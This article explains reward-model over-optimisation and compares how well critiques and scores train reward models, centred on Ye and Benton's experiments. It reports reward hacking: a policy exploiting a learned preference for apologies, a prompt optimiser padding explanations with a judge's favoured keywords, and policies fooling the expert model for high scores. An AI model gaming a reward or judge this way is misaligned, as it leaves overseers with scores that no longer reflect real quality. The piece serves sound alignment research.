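A reward model that slightly overrates long letters to landlords might still pick the better letter nine times out of ten on a benchmark, but a policy that trains against it for long enough will start writing 400-word letters. This is over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to favour answers containing apologies, which the policy exploited until training collapsed.

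A reward model that has learned why answers are good should make fewer errors of this kind. If critiques teach those reasons better than scores do, a policy should train for longer before its quality starts to fall.

### When quality starts to fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of the problem. Human labels would have cost too much, so a large reward model stood in for people. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised answers against the smaller models, and had the large model score the results. Its scores rose at first and then fell. When the researchers sampled many answers and kept the one that a small reward model scored highest, the improvement followed the formula

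improvement = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of a standard measure of distance from the original policy, and α and β depend on the reward model and its training data. Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25. The improvement is then greatest when the small model picks the best of about 150 answers. Picking the best of 22,000 is no better than picking the best of six.

More labels reduced over-optimisation, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the benefit grows slowly. The best achievable improvement is roughly proportional to

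√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is how far the policy may move from its starting point. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, so the policy can usefully move twice as far, but the improvement grows by only about 41%. A model supplied the labels here too.

Aouad and colleagues also prove bounds of this form for a simplified case, in which knowing the quality of one answer does not help predict the quality of any other. Critiques are promising because that assumption is often false. A comment such as "this law does not exist" describes a fault that can also appear in letters the annotator never saw.

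### An expert, a weaker grader and a policy

The most direct comparison of scores and written feedback under optimisation is *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, by Christine Ye and Joe Benton. They were interested in tasks where experts can judge a model's work well but have time to judge only a little of it. No people took part. A strong model played the expert, and a weaker one served as both the policy and the starting point for the reward model. Training went in rounds:

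1. The expert criticises some of the policy's answers in detail and scores each one out of 100.
2. The reward model learns from these judgments.
3. The policy trains against the reward model.
4. The expert judges some of the policy's new answers, the reward model learns from those judgments too, and training continues.

In one task, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words on topics such as phrases of one to five words. Claude Opus 4.1 was the expert, with instructions to value coherence and technique and to dislike clichés and explicit philosophical musings. When it graded the same story repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of four to five points.

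In the other task, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for AI alignment research and had to plan the best first experiment that would take about a week. The roughly 360 proposals came from two training programmes for researchers. Claude Opus 4.5 was the expert.

Ye and Benton measured success by the share of the performance gap that each method recovered:

share recovered = (final score − starting score) / (highest score − starting score).

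All three scores come from the expert. The policy reached the highest score by training directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 judgments. This raised scores by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans, so recovering 35% of the gap means an improvement of about 14 points for stories but only about six for plans. The percentages also depend on where Ye and Benton cut off direct training, which they chose by hand because the policy's answers eventually became repetitive.

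| What the reward model or policy learned from | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| No expert feedback, weak model grades with the expert's instructions | 8% | 39% |
| Prompt optimisation | 0% | 25% |
| Rubrics in the reward model's prompt | up to 35% | about 35% |
| Fine-tuning on full written judgments, most data | 100% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning on full written judgments, less data | about 80% | 100% |
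| Fine-tuning on written feedback without scores | about 80% | not tested |
| Fine-tuning on scores alone | early over-optimisation | not tested |

### Written judgments and scores alone

The most successful reward models learned to reproduce the expert's whole judgment, including the critique, the deliberation about the score and the score. For stories, they recovered the whole gap with a third as many expert judgments as direct training, and 80% of it with as few as a twentieth as many. For research plans, they recovered the whole gap with a tenth as many.

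These savings would still leave a lot of human work. Ye and Benton's figures imply that direct training on stories takes about 150,000 judgments, a third of which is 50,000. If a human expert needed ten minutes to read and criticise a story, 50,000 judgments would take more than 8,000 hours, and the 7,500 needed to recover 80% of the gap would take 1,250 hours. The reward model also needed thousands of judgments at the start, because fine-tuning it on a small first batch reduced its agreement with the expert.

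To test whether the scores were necessary, Ye and Benton gave the reward model the expert's feedback on a story and had it write its own judgment, including a score. They discarded judgments that mentioned the feedback, then trained the reward model to write the remaining ones without seeing the feedback. The training worked equally well with or without the expert's score in the feedback, so the critiques must have conveyed roughly how good each story was. This is unsurprising, because Opus, the expert, wrote each critique at length as the basis for a score. Readers may not be able to tell which answer an annotator preferred from a short human critique such as "A is too long, but B invents a law", so this result doesn't mean that annotators can stop supplying labels.

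The reward model trained on scores alone did much worse. Ye and Benton replaced its written judgment with a numerical output and trained it to predict the expert's score. It started with about 20,000 scores and received another 10,000 each round, while the model trained on critiques without scores started with 3,000 critiques and received 1,500 each round. Despite the larger amount of data, over-optimisation began within 200 training steps in every round. New scores restored the model's agreement with the expert each time, but the agreement soon collapsed again.

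A score out of 100 can carry up to 6.7 bits of information, compared with one bit for a preference label. The scores-only model therefore had finer-grained data than preference labels would have given it, which makes its failure more striking. But Ye and Benton did not test preference labels.

### Feedback placed in a prompt

Developers can also use feedback without changing any model's parameters. In one method, the expert model read ten stories along with its own judgments and the weak model's, then wrote a rubric to help the weak model grade like the expert. Ye and Benton generated 20 such rubrics for stories and used the three that brought the weak model's judgments closest to the expert's.

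For stories, the rubrics recovered up to 35% of the gap with about 3,000 expert judgments, 50 times fewer than direct training. Almost all the improvement came in the first round, and later rubrics did little to correct the reward model once the policy had changed. Most of the expert's judgments were used to choose between rubrics and check for over-optimisation rather than to write the rubrics. For research plans, the rubrics recovered about 35% of the gap with 30 times fewer judgments, but the weak model recovered 39% with no expert feedback.

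Examples of the expert's grading worked less reliably. Using the same examples for every story was largely ineffective, but using separate examples for each topic recovered about 35% of the gap. Neither approach helped with research plans. Choosing the examples where the weak model was most uncertain, or disagreed most with the expert, was no better than choosing at random.

Prompt optimisation changes the policy's instructions instead of the reward model's. A language model reads feedback on the policy's answers, rewrites the instructions to address it, and repeats this with new answers. For landlord letters, it might add "cite only laws you can verify". With hundreds to thousands of expert judgments, prompt optimisation recovered none of the gap for stories and 25% for research plans. Haiku 4.5 may have been better at following improved instructions, but the two tasks also differed in other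 ways.

Prompt optimisation can exploit a judge's errors too. In a case from *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a model judging an agent's explanations favoured certain keywords. The optimiser detected this and changed the agent's instructions so that every explanation began with boilerplate full of those words. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the change added nothing of substance.

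### Tracking agreement with the expert

Ye and Benton also looked for a way to predict whether a reward model would be useful before training a policy with it. They started from the effect of one small training step. If π(y) is the probability that the policy writes answer y to a request, and R(y) is the expert's score for it, then the policy's average expert score changes by

ΔJ = Σ Δπ(y) × R(y),

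summed over all possible answers and averaged over requests. Training changes these probabilities according to each answer's advantage, A(y), which here is the reward model's score minus its average for that request. As an approximation,

Δπ(y) ≈ η × π(y) × A(y),

where η is a small positive number. Substituting this into the first formula gives

ΔJ ≈ η × average of [R(y) × A(y)],

where the average is over answers the policy writes. The advantages for each request average zero, so subtracting the expert's average score from R(y) changes nothing. The expert's scores should therefore rise if the expert and the reward model tend to rate the same answers above average.

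The advantage correlation measures this tendency. It is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of advantages for each request, averaged over requests. Suppose an expert gives four letters 80, 60, 40 and 20, while the reward model gives them 70, 80, 50 and 40. The expert's advantages are 30, 10, −10 and −30, and the reward model's are 10, 20, −10 and −20. Their correlation is 0.85, even though the two disagree about which letter is best. The correlation is calculated within each request because, across requests, two graders could appear to agree just by both giving higher scores to easy topics.

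The measure was useful for choosing between similar reward models. Rubrics with a higher correlation at the start usually led to better policies. But measuring the correlation accurately took about 1,000 expert judgments, and a positive correlation did not guarantee improvement. The small-step approximation often predicted that the expert's scores would rise when they were falling. Ye and Benton suggest that incoherence, invented facts and excessive length can make quality collapse suddenly, which an estimate based on small changes would miss.

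They also trained new policies from scratch with reward models saved from different rounds. These reward models agreed with the expert about equally well on the original policy's stories. The first-round model, which had been trained only on such stories, could not recover the whole gap, but the second-round and third-round models could. Training on judgments of the policy's later answers had improved these models in a way that a test on its early answers could not detect. This supports collecting fresh critiques as the policy changes.

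### The reasons or the form of the reward model

Unlike the more successful reward models, the scores-only model never received the expert's reasons and produced a number without first writing a judgment. Either difference could explain why it failed, so the experiment doesn't establish that the information in the critiques caused the better results.

Two controls could separate these explanations. The first would train a reward model to write a judgment before scoring, but reward it only for matching the expert's score. The second would train a model on the expert's critiques, then fit a numerical output to it so that it scores answers without writing anything. If the first model failed early and the second did not, the expert's reasons would be the likely explanation. The opposite result would favour the written form. All the models would need training on the same stories, with several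 runs each.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, came close to running the first control. A large model, gpt-oss-120b, served as the expert and scored answers to general requests from 0 to 9. Every policy trained with a smaller judge that gave a score immediately showed severe over-optimisation. Judges that reasoned in text but learned only from the expert's scores also led to over-optimisation. When judges first learned to imitate the expert's reasoning, the expert's scores for the resulting policies kept rising.

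Those results suggest that the expert's reasoning mattered more than the written form. The two kinds of reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters agreed with the expert almost equally on a fixed test (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.85 without imitation and 0.86 with it), but training with them produced very different policies. When the judge gave a score immediately, rubrics from the expert improved its agreement with the expert but did not prevent over-optimisation.

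However, when Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the policies had earned their high scores by fooling the expert model, not by answering well. The experiment therefore shows which judges helped a policy score well with the expert, not which ones made it more useful. Ye and Benton's measure has the same weakness, because the same expert supplied the feedback and scored the results.

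*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) provides further evidence that writing out reasons offers little protection by itself. The researchers trained judges of creative writing on verdicts from a larger model, which had learned from Reddit votes. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on a fixed test. But in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained with verdict-only judges reached a higher peak rating from the larger model. Their average lead across all eight settings was 126 Elo points, enough to win about 67% of comparisons.

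The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning either. When a different model compared the best stories from two of the settings, it preferred the verdict-only side in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to an even split to show a clear preference. Stories could also lose variety and still get high ratings. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the verdict-only side began with the same line.

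In *Echo-N1* (2025), an earlier experiment on empathetic conversation, the scalar reward model was slightly more accurate on a fixed test than the generative one. However, training with the scalar model led to severe over-optimisation, while training with the generative model stayed stable. Comparing answers with a reference answer and giving only all-or-nothing rewards also made training more robust, so the written form may not fully explain the difference.

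### What a test with human experts would add

Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, though they report that the differences between methods were large compared with the variation between runs. They compared scores alone against written feedback on just one task and one model. No one appears to have published a replication yet, or a version with human experts.

Li and colleagues provide the closest evidence from human critiques. They found that a reward model trained partly on such critiques produced a better policy than one trained on labels alone. However, they trained each policy for only 100 steps, which may be too few to reveal over-optimisation.

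Using human experts instead of Opus could favour either scores or critiques. Experts would write less, tire, and disagree about what makes a story good, so a reward model might learn less from their critiques. But their scores would also be noisier, and their critiques might at least show whether two experts disagreed about the plot or only about how harshly to grade.

A fair test would give each format the same number of expert hours. Other experts, who supplied none of the feedback, would then judge the stories without knowing which policy wrote them. They should also judge stories from several points in training, because a comparison only at the end could miss a policy that was better before over-optimisation set in.
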